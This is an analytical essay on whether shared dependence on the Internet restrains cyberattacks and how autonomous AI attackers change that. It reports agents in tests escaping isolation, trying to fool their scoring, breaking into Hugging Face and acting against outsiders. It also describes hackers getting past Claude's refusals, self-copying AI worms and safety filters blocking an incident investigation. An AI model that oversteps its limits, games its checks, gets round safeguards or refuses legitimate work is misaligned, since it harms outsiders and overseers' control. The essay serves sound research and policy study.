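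The positions on substance had hardly moved. Russia again pressed for legally binding agreements and also wanted improvements to a directory of official contacts, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian association for information security. The directory, launched in May 2024, lists whom to reach in each participating government during a serious incident, and the UN tests it with a message every six months. It is a modest but practical achievement, because a government whose worm has escaped could use it to warn others before they mistake the worm for a deliberate attack.

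France, Japan, Brazil and other states described AI as a force multiplier that finds software flaws automatically and lets poorly resourced attackers do more. The Pacific Islands Forum, Bangladesh, Ghana, Switzerland and others raised concerns about cables, satellites and data centres, according to UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*. Pacific island states depend on very few cables and have little ability to attack anyone else's. Their support for protection is no doubt sincere, but it is not evidence of whether Russia or China would hold back.

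The two thematic groups are due to meet for the first time from 7 to 11 December 2026. Australia and Egypt lead the group on new threats and technological developments that affect critical infrastructure, so AI belongs on its agenda. Malaysia and the Netherlands lead the other, on the basic skills and institutions countries need to protect themselves. Both groups are informal and can only pass their conclusions to the plenary, where any state can block them.

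### Older promises about cables

The cyber norms only partly protect undersea cables because they apply only to the use of information and communications technology. Hacking the computers that manage a cable might break the infrastructure norm, but dragging an anchor across the same cable would fall under the law of the sea.

That law dates from 1884, when an international convention made it an offence to break an undersea telegraph cable, deliberately or through culpable negligence. The convention is stricter than the 2015 norm because it binds the states that joined it and covers negligent as well as intentional damage. However, it expressly leaves states at war free to act as they like, because the governments of the 1880s were unwilling to give up the option of cutting a shared network in wartime.

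The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 requires each member to punish its own ships and nationals for breaking cables under the high seas. Enforcement therefore depends largely on the country whose flag the ship flies, which may have no stake in the cable. The dispute over whether Finland could try the officers of the Eagle S arose from this rule. China and Russia have joined the convention, but the United States has not.

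In September 2024 the United States, the European Union and several of their partners endorsed a joint statement in New York on the security of undersea cables. They encouraged governments to choose trustworthy suppliers, build more varied routes and share information about threats. China and Russia did not endorse the statement, and its advice on suppliers was in effect a warning against Chinese companies. If governments follow that advice, the cables will probably be safer from tampering, but the rivals will share fewer of them.

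Russia accepted the sentence on undersea cables in the 2025 UN report. That promise was so limited that Russia's reported exercise near Svalbard did not break it, because practising does no damage.

### A shared stake or a cheap promise?

The first evidence of a real common interest is that the talks survived. States agreed on three annual reports and a final one between 2022 and 2025, while Russia was fighting in Ukraine. Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026), in *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, a chapter of UNIDIR's study of the working group, find that protecting critical infrastructure was one of the three subjects that came up most widely. Delegates mentioned it in at least 40 per cent of their statements under three or more of the six agenda items, which suggests that governments consider it important.

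But Dominioni and Persi Paoli credit the group's consensus to hard-working diplomats, a patient chair who moved in small steps, and support from UN staff. They do not list common dependence on the Internet as a reason. They think the dispute over new norms, the worsening security situation and states' caution about committing themselves held the group back.

RUSI gives a blunter explanation, that the negotiators could agree because they had excluded the most important threats to peace from the talks, including spying and, except in general terms, offensive operations. "No major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations," it concludes, and some Western governments were not unhappy with the deadlock because it left them free to act. It attributes Russia's campaign for a treaty to a wish to constrain the United States in a technology where Russia was far behind. If RUSI is right,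 a state's call for binding rules is no better evidence of restraint than a refusal to accept them.

RUSI's view has two problems. Under a consensus rule, the text can be no stronger than the least willing state will accept, so a weak text doesn't prove that most states wanted one. And a promise can be easy to make because the states making it have a real stake in what it protects. If the failure of the domain name system would hurt Russia, China and the United States alike, they give up nothing by promising to leave it alone, so the entanglement argument would lead us to expect easy agreement on this point.

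States' shared stake in the Internet was not enough to produce a clear rule. They were willing to call attacks on its availability a concern, but they never made the commission's ban a twelfth norm. Some may have feared that recognising a "public core" would endorse the way the Internet is now run, which Russia and China would like to change so that governments have more control. Others may have wanted to keep their options open.

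A better test is to compare what states have promised with what they have done. The UN's strongest language protects critical infrastructure, yet states have repeatedly attacked it or prepared to, as with Ukraine's grid in 2015, NotPetya in 2017, and the implants in Iran and America. No state is known to have tried to bring down the Internet's routing or naming worldwide, although the UN's language protecting these common systems is its weakest. Hackers suspected of working for governments have redirected domain names in order to spy, but the commission's wording would mostly allow that. If UN promises were restraining states, we would expect them to attack critical infrastructure less than the Internet's common systems.

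The pattern fits entanglement fairly well, since an attack on the naming system would hurt the attacker far more than an attack on one country's grid. It also fits more ordinary explanations, such as the difficulty of bringing down a system with hundreds of backup servers, or the lack of any reason to try. It does not support the idea that UN norms add much restraint beyond what self-interest already provides.

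Norms might have more effect if governments built them into their own laws and institutions. In *A UN Effect*, a study of how the European Union applies the eleven norms, Pawlak (2026) argues that agreement alone does not shape international security and that the result depends mostly on what governments do at home. Several Western governments, however, are moving towards offensive operations. According to a separate RUSI commentary, the United States promises in its new cyber strategy to act "swiftly, deliberately, and proactively" against threats, Germany is drafting legislation that could allow more offensive operations in peacetime, and Denmark is recruiting hackers. An operation against a criminal's server, for example, need not break any norm. But RUSI estimates that perhaps fifty countries now have offensive capabilities, and no outside body checks how they use them.

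RUSI proposes that states agree not to place malware in each other's infrastructure in peacetime for later use. Such a norm would test restraint because the major powers would have to give up something they value. It would also be very hard to verify, and each side would probably accuse the other of cheating while describing its own access as intelligence work. The closest precedent is a 2015 promise between the United States and China not to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. RUSI says the deal collapsed within months, partly because the two governments disagreed about which thefts served national security.

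### Carrying the norms over to military AI

Diplomatic talks on military AI have begun much as those on cyberspace did. The first informal UN exchanges took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says they could lead to a permanent forum, though the great powers are reluctant to write norms together.

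At the June meeting Persi Paoli, who heads UNIDIR's work on security and technology, said that states should build on the frameworks they have developed for AI in general rather than start from scratch (Opinio Juris, *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*, 2026). In September UNIDIR published a paper on the cyber norms, Lopez Conte's *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), which looks for lessons from two decades of cyber talks in four areas: convergence between states, cooperation, accountability and confidence building.

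Confidence building is the most promising of the four. A directory of contacts would work just as well for an incident with a military AI system as for an escaped worm, and rivals have already agreed on one. Accountability is the least promising, because RUSI considers the lack of it the chief problem with the cyber norms, and states that copied those norms would inherit that problem.

EU Cyber Direct warns that AI brings "forms of autonomy that strain norms written for human-directed conduct". The UN norm on critical infrastructure is a good example because it forbids a state to damage such infrastructure "intentionally". If an AI system attacks a power station that no officer told it to attack, the government that launched it can say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody intended the damage.

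## What tests and incidents show about autonomous AI attackers

Since 2025, AI companies, government testers and victims have described several operations in which an AI system chose most of the steps itself. In two of them, the system targeted organisations that no person had chosen.

Who chose the target matters, as well as how much of the work the AI did. Operators' reasons for caution still apply when the AI does all the work but attacks only what they chose, whereas if it picks its own target, perhaps nobody weighed the consequences.

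| Case | Who set the goal | What the AI did alone | Did it stay within its targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | The operators | Most of the technical work | Yes, as far as is known |
| Break-in at nine Mexican agencies, 2025–2026 | One operator | Scanning and refining attack code, under direction | Yes, as far as is known |
| British tests of Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | The testers | Every step of simulated attacks | Yes |
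| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI set puzzles, and the agents chose Hugging Face | The whole attack | No |
| British test on the open Internet, July 2026 | The testers set puzzles, and the agents chose outsiders | Every step | No |

### Spying with Claude in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, discovered that hackers were using Claude to break into organisations. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and confirms a handful of successful break-ins.

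Human hackers chose the targets. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, but the hackers got around this by posing as employees of security firms doing defensive tests and dividing the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

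Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, but the figure depends on how one measures work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The person accounted for only about 4 per cent of the total time but used it to decide whether to attack. The operators also approved the use of stolen passwords to move deeper into a network and made the final choice of what to steal. These decisions gave them several chances to stop if they were worried about the consequences.

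Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. They succeeded in a handful of about 30 attempts, but without a figure for the same hackers working by hand, it is hard to say whether Claude improved their success rate.

Outsiders cannot check most of this account, because only Anthropic could see how the hackers used Claude. The company also argues in the same document that defenders need models like its own. Its admission that Claude made things up is easier to believe, because it makes the product look worse.

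### Simulated attacks in 2026

Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. In testing, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the American think tank CSIS. It found thousands of serious flaws and developed working attack code in 72.4 per cent of attempts. Anthropic gave access to the model only to selected companies.

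The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, in which staff told the model to attack and gave it access to the target networks. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of data. No model could complete puzzles at that level before April 2025.

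A harder test simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete control. AISI estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts. The newer version also completed three of ten attempts at a second simulation, focused on the computers that run industrial equipment, which no model had finished before.

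Small improvements can make a large difference to a long attack. Suppose every step has the same chance of success, p, and a single failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing 32 steps is then

p³²

Finishing three attempts in ten implies a success rate per step, p, of about 96.3 per cent, and finishing six in ten implies about 98.4 per cent. The number of completed attacks therefore doubles if the failure rate per step falls only from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent. This calculation simplifies real attempts, in which a model can retry a failed step. The improvement may also be partly luck. If the two versions were equally good and finished nine of their twenty attempts between them, the newer one would still finish six or more about 18 per cent of the time.

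Other results suggest the progress is real. In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. Those rates imply nearly threefold and nearly sixfold growth per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted, though it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

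The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, the kind a power company or large cloud provider should have.

Later models may do better. In August 2026 OpenAI required extra monitoring of its forthcoming Astra models because they might have "cyber-critical capabilities", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then, other recent models had carried out real attacks on outsiders during tests.

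### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face while they were supposed to be solving puzzles. Hugging Face is a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent here is one running copy of a model that can use a computer to carry out a task.

The puzzles came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent had to use a specified flaw to break into a practice program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into this way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

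Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs the events from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and from the messages the agents sent each other.

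On 8 July an agent with an impossible task began leaving messages in an internal service that agents used to install software. Other agents found the messages, and over the following days about 1,200 agents used the service as an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But some had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the flags. These agents began looking for ways to fool it by tampering with the practice programs, the records of their own actions or the scoring itself.

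On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the Internet. By the next afternoon agents were running commands on the company's servers. About 700 joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly took part.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scoring program worked, rather than to steal answers. The agents were looking for records of other ExploitGym runs that might give them clues. OpenAI's version of the scoring program did not check how an agent had obtained its flag. The flags they already had would have passed, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

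Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. When another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorisation and continued. A few agents refused. Some left the message board, and some took destructive action to stop others from transferring private data.

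The damage was limited. The attackers reached some internal datasets and several credentials, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets or the software it distributes. Tampering could have made the damage much worse, because many developers download and run files from Hugging Face, much as the victims of NotPetya and SolarWinds installed tampered updates.

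Parts of this account may be unreliable. OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood could examine and could remove confidential information from their report, though they say the report notes any important removals. The records were so long that the three researchers relied heavily on AI agents to read them, including agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The researchers caught several mistakes and expect there are others. But OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside researchers agree on the main point, that AI agents ran the intrusion.

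### Harm that no person chose

Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face. The company calls the incident evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Stuxnet and NotPetya, by contrast, were attacks that people chose to launch.

People made the choices that allowed the break-in. OpenAI ran the agents without many of the protections in its customers' versions, gave them tasks that some could not complete, and connected them to a service with unknown flaws. Staff had noticed agents using a message board and gaining access to the Internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how serious that behavior was. None of these decisions involved weighing the consequences of an attack on Hugging Face or who would suffer them. Of the five conditions for restraint, control was the one that failed.

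OpenAI later found that the protections in its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during these tasks. Its monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face, had it been running. The incident is therefore better evidence of what a capable model may do when its owner has removed the protections than of how an ordinary customer's agent behaves. A government or criminal gang that wanted an attacking agent would probably remove them too.

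When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system had carried it out, but not which model or whose, and it could not tell that no person had chosen it as a target. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July. OpenAI is American and Hugging Face has close ties to the American AI industry, and the two cooperated once they knew the source. If the agents had broken into a Chinese cloud provider instead, the Chinese government would have had several days to wonder whether Washington was behind the attack.

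Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours rather than the days it says this would usually take. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The company then used GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese firm Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Rivals share AI models as well as cables and operating systems, and here a Chinese model made it easier to investigate an attack by American models.

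A second incident followed within two weeks. While testing models on two cybersecurity puzzles, AISI found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident Report*. This happened in 10 of 122 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed and did no known harm, according to the technical paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

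AISI had disabled some of the safeguards and deliberately given the agents Internet access. It had not explicitly told them what they were forbidden to do there, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. AISI's agents broke fewer explicit rules than OpenAI's, which had escaped from isolation and knew they were allowed to use only the specified flaw. But because the AISI incident involved another company's model and a different tester, it makes it harder to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as the fault of one odd research model.

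### The PHP flaws of October 2026

The agents at OpenAI and AISI attacked particular organisations. AI can also find a flaw in software that nearly everyone uses, exposing rivals to attack at the same time.

On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run commands on a web server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI found both. *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of them using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI credited with the discovery. People chose which software to examine, and they intended to fix it.

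Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program, so once the fixes came out, attackers could use them to find the flaw and attack websites that had not been updated. According to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, websites in China, Russia and the United States were all exposed until they were updated, and many servers were running outdated versions. Someone had already begun exploiting the flaw on 17 October, four days before the fixes were released.

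By 22 October the Internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked. Japanese banks still went offline, according to Constantin (2026) in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (the BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency). If the officials were right, fear of the flaws interrupted services more than attacks did in those first days.

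Experts interviewed for *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) said that much of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Several firms traced attempts to exploit the bug to botnets, networks of hijacked machines that criminals use to flood websites with traffic.

On 26 October the American cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed that attackers had exploited the PHP flaws. Researchers had still not seen the mass exploitation many had feared, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Three days later, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had recorded at least six successful attacks. Another firm, Dream, claimed that a Chinese group had broken into servers affiliated with the US government by combining the PHP flaws with a flaw in Linux, in an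 attack tailored to one vendor's firewall.

If Dream is right, a Chinese group exploited a flaw that Chinese websites also had, and suffered no harm from doing so. Breaking into one server through PHP does not break PHP for anyone else, so an attacker can carry out a very narrow attack through software that the whole world depends on. A government can also update its own servers before it attacks.

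The outcome is only weak evidence about AI attackers. The flaws were hard to exploit, defenders had been warned, and people with ordinary tools could have made most of the attempts. The outcome might have been very different with a flaw that was easier to exploit.

### How far the sceptics are right

CSIS argues that fears of autonomous attacks are misplaced for now, because AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper. The security company CrowdStrike counted 89 per cent more attacks by adversaries using AI in 2025 than in 2024, but most relied on familiar techniques. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times more likely to click on a deceptive email if AI had written it. Ransomware, deceptive emails and stolen passwords long predate AI, but criminals now need less time to use them.

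The article's example of a more typical AI-assisted attack is the break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. A single operator used Claude and ChatGPT to scan hundreds of servers and refine attack code, and got further than they could have alone. Claude refused to help at first, but the operator got around the refusal within 40 minutes. The AI sped up the attack, but the operator still directed every stage.

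CSIS is mostly right that the methods are familiar. The espionage campaign relied on standard security tools, and the break-in at Hugging Face began with credentials that someone had left in public. But familiar methods can do enormous damage, as they did in the 2017 NotPetya attack, which didn't use AI. How far and how fast an attack spreads matters more to its victims than whether it is a new kind of attack.

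Later evidence has weakened the claim that AI is not finding unknown flaws at scale. CSIS itself reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious ones, but argues that there is a large gap between what AI does in a laboratory and what attackers really use. In July, OpenAI's agents partly closed that gap when they found unknown flaws in working systems and used them within days. However, these agents were not run by criminals, and they used a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The agents most involved also used an enormous amount of computing power. The investigators needed about $400,000 in computing credits just to analyse the records.

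That cost may not protect anyone for long. OpenAI expects many other models, including some that anyone can download, to reach similar abilities soon. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its own failure as an industry-wide problem, but AISI's measurements also point to fast progress.

Sceptics argue that people remain central, and this is true of the known attacks that somebody ordered. Human operators chose the victims and made the main decisions in the espionage campaign and in Mexico. In the Hugging Face case, however, no operator was directing the attack. The evidence of AI acting without direction therefore comes mainly from tests that went wrong, while the evidence of how governments and criminals use AI comes from operations they supervised. In none of these cases did an attacker deliberately release an agent and leave it to choose its own victims.

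CrowdStrike expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most from AI, including the ransomware gang Akira and North Korea's hackers. They know enough to check what a model produces but used to lack the staff to work on a large scale. North Korea's remote workers already use AI to invent identities, disguise their faces in video interviews and hold three or four jobs at once. Beginners gain less, because tools sold to them for as little as $300 often produce faulty code that they cannot fix. CSIS warns that AI makes attribution harder by removing the habits of language and programming that investigators use to identify a group.

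None of these attacks damaged the Internet as a whole. The spies took data, AISI's agents failed, and the agents at Hugging Face got into one company's systems and a few others. All of the attackers needed working networks to reach their goals, so we can infer little from these cases about an agent whose goal does not depend on the Internet.

The closest thing to such damage happened inside OpenAI, on a very small scale. By 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, heavy activity by earlier agents had knocked out the service they used to install software and exchange messages. OpenAI's staff rebuilt the service, which also erased the agents' message board. An agent started a new board on 8 July, the day the service was back.

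## Does autonomy remove the restraint?

Worries about autonomous AI attackers usually combine three claims. The first is that an AI system has nothing to lose if the Internet breaks. The second is that its operator may have a lot to lose but be unable to control how far an attack spreads. The third is that some people who obtain these systems have little to lose.

All three could be true, but each weakens a different condition for restraint. An AI with no stake of its own weakens concern, an attack that spreads weakens control, and an operator who hardly needs the shared infrastructure weakens return. The conditions of foresight and no way round depend mostly on how well AI can predict and direct the damage.

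### An attacker with no stake of its own

An AI system has no savings, exports or voters to lose, but the inequality describes whoever decides to attack. If a general orders an AI system to shut down a foreign bank, the general's own country still suffers the blowback. The AI's lack of a stake changes less than it seems to, because the NotPetya malware had no stake either, and a human hacker on a government salary may not lose much personally.

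Autonomy does leave fewer chances to stop an attack. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the operators using Claude reviewed its findings before they let it go further. Someone who notices at that point that the target's network leads to a bank at home can call off the attack. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) defines an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that picks its own targets and actions within limits set by a state, without a person approving each engagement. In the paper, human control depends on how far the state understands the system, can predict its actions, has the means and time to override it, and can check afterwards what it did. A government that cares about blowback but cannot override its weapon has to get the decision right at launch.

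The law of armed conflict requires many states to review new weapons before using them. According to Nayak and colleagues, no state has publicly reviewed an AI cyber weapon.

Developers can try to build the operator's concern into the system by training it or telling it what to avoid. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this works only sometimes, since only a few of the agents refused to take part.

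### More attacks, more accidents

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) is the most systematic survey of how AI might change cyber conflict. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 propositions about cyber conflict compiled by Healey, Jervis and a co-author, then asked how AI would affect each one. He calls his answers preliminary and reaches no overall verdict on which side gains.

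Speed matters less than people often assume. AI mainly speeds up the slow parts of an attack, such as finding a flaw or working out what a program does. Scanning a network or copying a file is already fast, and AI is slow by comparison. Attackers may also go slowly on purpose to avoid setting off alarms. Decisions about whether to attack will stay slow as long as people want to make them themselves. Lohn thinks governments may hand those decisions to AI more because they fear a rival will do so first than because AI is good at making them.

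AI could make a crisis calmer by preparing attacks faster. If it could find a new way into an enemy's network within hours, a commander would feel less pressure to use an existing one before losing it.

The number of attacks is a bigger problem. More attempts give an attacker more confidence that at least one will succeed, but they also make it more likely that one will cause unintended damage. Suppose each attack has a 1 per cent chance of causing serious unintended damage. The chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent for ten attacks and 63 per cent for a hundred. If AI halved the risk of each attack but let a state carry out a hundred instead of ten, the overall chance would still rise from about 10 per cent to 39 per cent.

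Operators can limit which systems an agent may touch and how long it may run, and fatigue or anger won't weaken limits written in code. But Stuxnet had both kinds of limit and still spread far beyond its target. AI agents are harder to limit because their usefulness comes from finding routes their operators did not think of, and OpenAI's agents broke the limits they had been given. A shutdown date is probably more dependable than a list of permitted targets because applying it takes no judgement, but it has to work in every copy.

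War may also make operators less willing to accept such limits. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that smaller wars could push governments and armed groups to deploy poorly controlled AI because they are short of time and staff. They call this the most speculative part of their study. Their argument assumes that such groups can get highly capable systems. Armies also have reasons to prefer weapons that behave predictably.

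### The argument for catastrophe

The strongest claim about lost control comes from Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They define a military AI cyber agent as one that plans and carries out a whole cyber operation by itself. Robots that escape human control eventually run out of fuel and ammunition, but software needs neither and can copy itself. Dubber and Lazar therefore think such agents could cause a catastrophe long before anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Their argument has six steps, some better supported by evidence than others.

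1. AI can do nearly all the work of an attack. Dubber and Lazar go through a standard seven-stage model, from studying the target to achieving the attack's purpose, and cite AI tools or real cases for each stage. In 2025 they considered the last stage the "weakest link", and they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent. The break-in at Hugging Face a year later makes this step much more convincing, since no person directed it.
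2. States will want agents that can attack power, water and fuel supplies. Volt Typhoon and Nitro Zeus show that states want access to such targets. Neither shows that a state would hand the attack over to an AI system.
3. Rivalry will lead states to deploy the agents before testing them properly. Dubber and Lazar infer this from arms races in general. Lohn's point about fear of a rival supports it, but he too is predicting.
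4. The agents will spread copies of themselves, or pieces of themselves, across many networks. This was mostly a forecast in 2025. Researchers have since built AI worms that do it in laboratories, on easy targets. Dubber and Lazar admit that running one large model in pieces on distant computers would be slow and hard to hide.
5. The operators will lose control, either during an attack or because an agent escapes during development. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI show that agents can attack outsiders during a test. They do not show that a self-copying weapon would escape its makers for good.
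6. The scattered copies will go on attacking, and nobody will be able to remove them all. Dubber and Lazar say that removal might require rebuilding large parts of the telecommunications network. They have no example of anything close to this.

The conclusion depends on all six steps. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true would be about 12 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, but the calculation shows why good evidence for the first step is not enough to establish the conclusion. A 12 per cent chance of losing control of such a weapon would still be alarming.

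Dubber and Lazar argue that autonomous agents would be less fragile than critics think, because computers exchange data in well-defined formats, which leave an agent less to misread than a robot on a battlefield. They add that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage without adapting. Their damage proves that a simple program can do great harm, but not that a complicated one would keep working for months among defenders who are trying to mislead it. Dubber and Lazar also doubt that a ban would help, because governments could not verify compliance and code is easy to copy.

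Their second step includes the motive that most undermines entanglement. A small state might build a cyber "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an enemy kills the state's leaders or cuts it off from the network. By the time the system acted, its owners would be dead or disconnected and have little left to lose, so blowback could not restrain it. A rival that knew about it might still be deterred, but by fear of retaliation. The owners would also have a reason to keep the system running in peacetime, when a false alarm would do them great harm.

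### What a large AI attacker needs

Even an AI with no interest in the Internet depends on physical infrastructure. The most capable models need expensive chips in large data centres with plenty of electricity and cooling. An attacker who uses them also needs working connections between the data centre and the victim. An attack that brought down the power or the cables too early would stop itself. This practical dependence applies even to an operator who does not care about trade or growth.

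Lohn notes that if attackers have to send their requests to an AI company's servers, the company can monitor and refuse those requests and keep records for investigators. He thinks companies in rival countries might all agree to shut out terrorists. Defenders can run large models on their own machines, but an attacker inside a victim's network often has to use a small program or risk discovery by sending data in and out.

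This reply is weaker for models that anyone can download. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm that ran an openly available model on the machines it captured. They released it 15 times in an isolated test network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. Within a week, it had copied itself to about 20 of them on average. No company could have cut off the worm's access to the model by closing an account, and switching off one machine wouldn't have done so either, because several could run the model.

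The worm faced no active defenders, and the researchers had planted the weaknesses. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) also got models to copy themselves between test servers. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they point out that few servers reachable from the Internet have suitable chips. Both limits will probably shrink as models get smaller and more companies buy chips for AI.

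A worm like this still depends on working computers and connections, but it needs only some of them, and it does not depend on the records on a hospital's computers or on its operator's export markets. It also needs the machines only until the operation ends, so its last command can be to wipe every machine it has reached.

### Whether the damage comes back

AI could also change how much infrastructure rivals share. Lohn expects that if a few AI systems write most new software, the same flaws may appear in products from many companies. Shared flaws could also arise if everyone relied on a few AI systems for defence. An attack on such a flaw would reach more of the world at once, including more of the attacker's own country. That would make the world more fragile, but it would give a careful state another reason to hold back from a broad attack.

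This depends on whether rivals use the same AI. If American companies wrote their code with American models and Chinese companies with Chinese ones, each country's software might have flaws that the other's did not. Either country could then exploit the other's flaws without harming itself, much as the CrowdStrike failure would have spared China. Software developers could also reduce shared flaws by telling the AI to vary its designs, which is easier than getting thousands of programmers to vary theirs.

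Lohn considers two opposite effects on the network. If people get most of their information through a few AI companies, those companies become hubs whose failure would affect almost everyone. But if small models run on phones and factory machines, those devices may need fewer connections, and owners could take some systems offline. These systems would be harder to attack, but their owners would also lose less from damage to the Internet and so have less reason to protect it.

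### Better maps and narrower attacks

A defender of AI weapons could argue that they would make cyberwar less dangerous for bystanders. Before an attack, AI could trace which companies, suppliers and countries depend on the target. With that information, a planner might have seen in 2017 that malware infecting Ukrainian offices could spread to Maersk and disrupt ports around the world. Attackers would be better able to foresee such harm, which they have often failed to do.

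Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *The End of the Gray Zone?*, expect AI to improve control as well. They start from Maschmeyer's argument that hackers who make an attack faster, more powerful or easier to control usually lose some of the other two. They think AI can reduce this trade-off because it can adapt to a network as it goes and keep track of many targets at once.

Their examples are attacks on Iran that they attribute to Israel. In October 2021 hackers disabled about 80 per cent of Iran's petrol stations, but deliberately spared some and warned the emergency services. In June 2022 hackers used security cameras at a steel plant in Khuzestan to check that the floor was clear, then caused a spill of molten steel. Both attacks show that hackers can limit harm to people while doing serious damage.

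Both cases are weaker evidence about AI. They took place before ChatGPT came out, and Bahrami and colleagues largely infer that AI helps Israel maintain such access. They also say that public sources contain no complete example of an AI-enabled strategic campaign. People seem to have achieved this precision without much help from language models.

If AI does make attacks more precise, each one will harm bystanders less, but there may be more of them, because attackers can avoid harming themselves. American officials would probably have frozen Saddam Hussein's accounts in 2003 if they had had a tool that affected nothing else. A planner with a good map of the shared infrastructure might decide not to attack, or might use the map to find where it is safe to strike.

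An inaccurate map of a target's links could be worse than no map. If an AI system made up findings, as Claude did in the 2025 campaign, and wrongly reported that a target had no links to the attacker's banks, a leader might approve an attack that they would otherwise have rejected out of vague unease.

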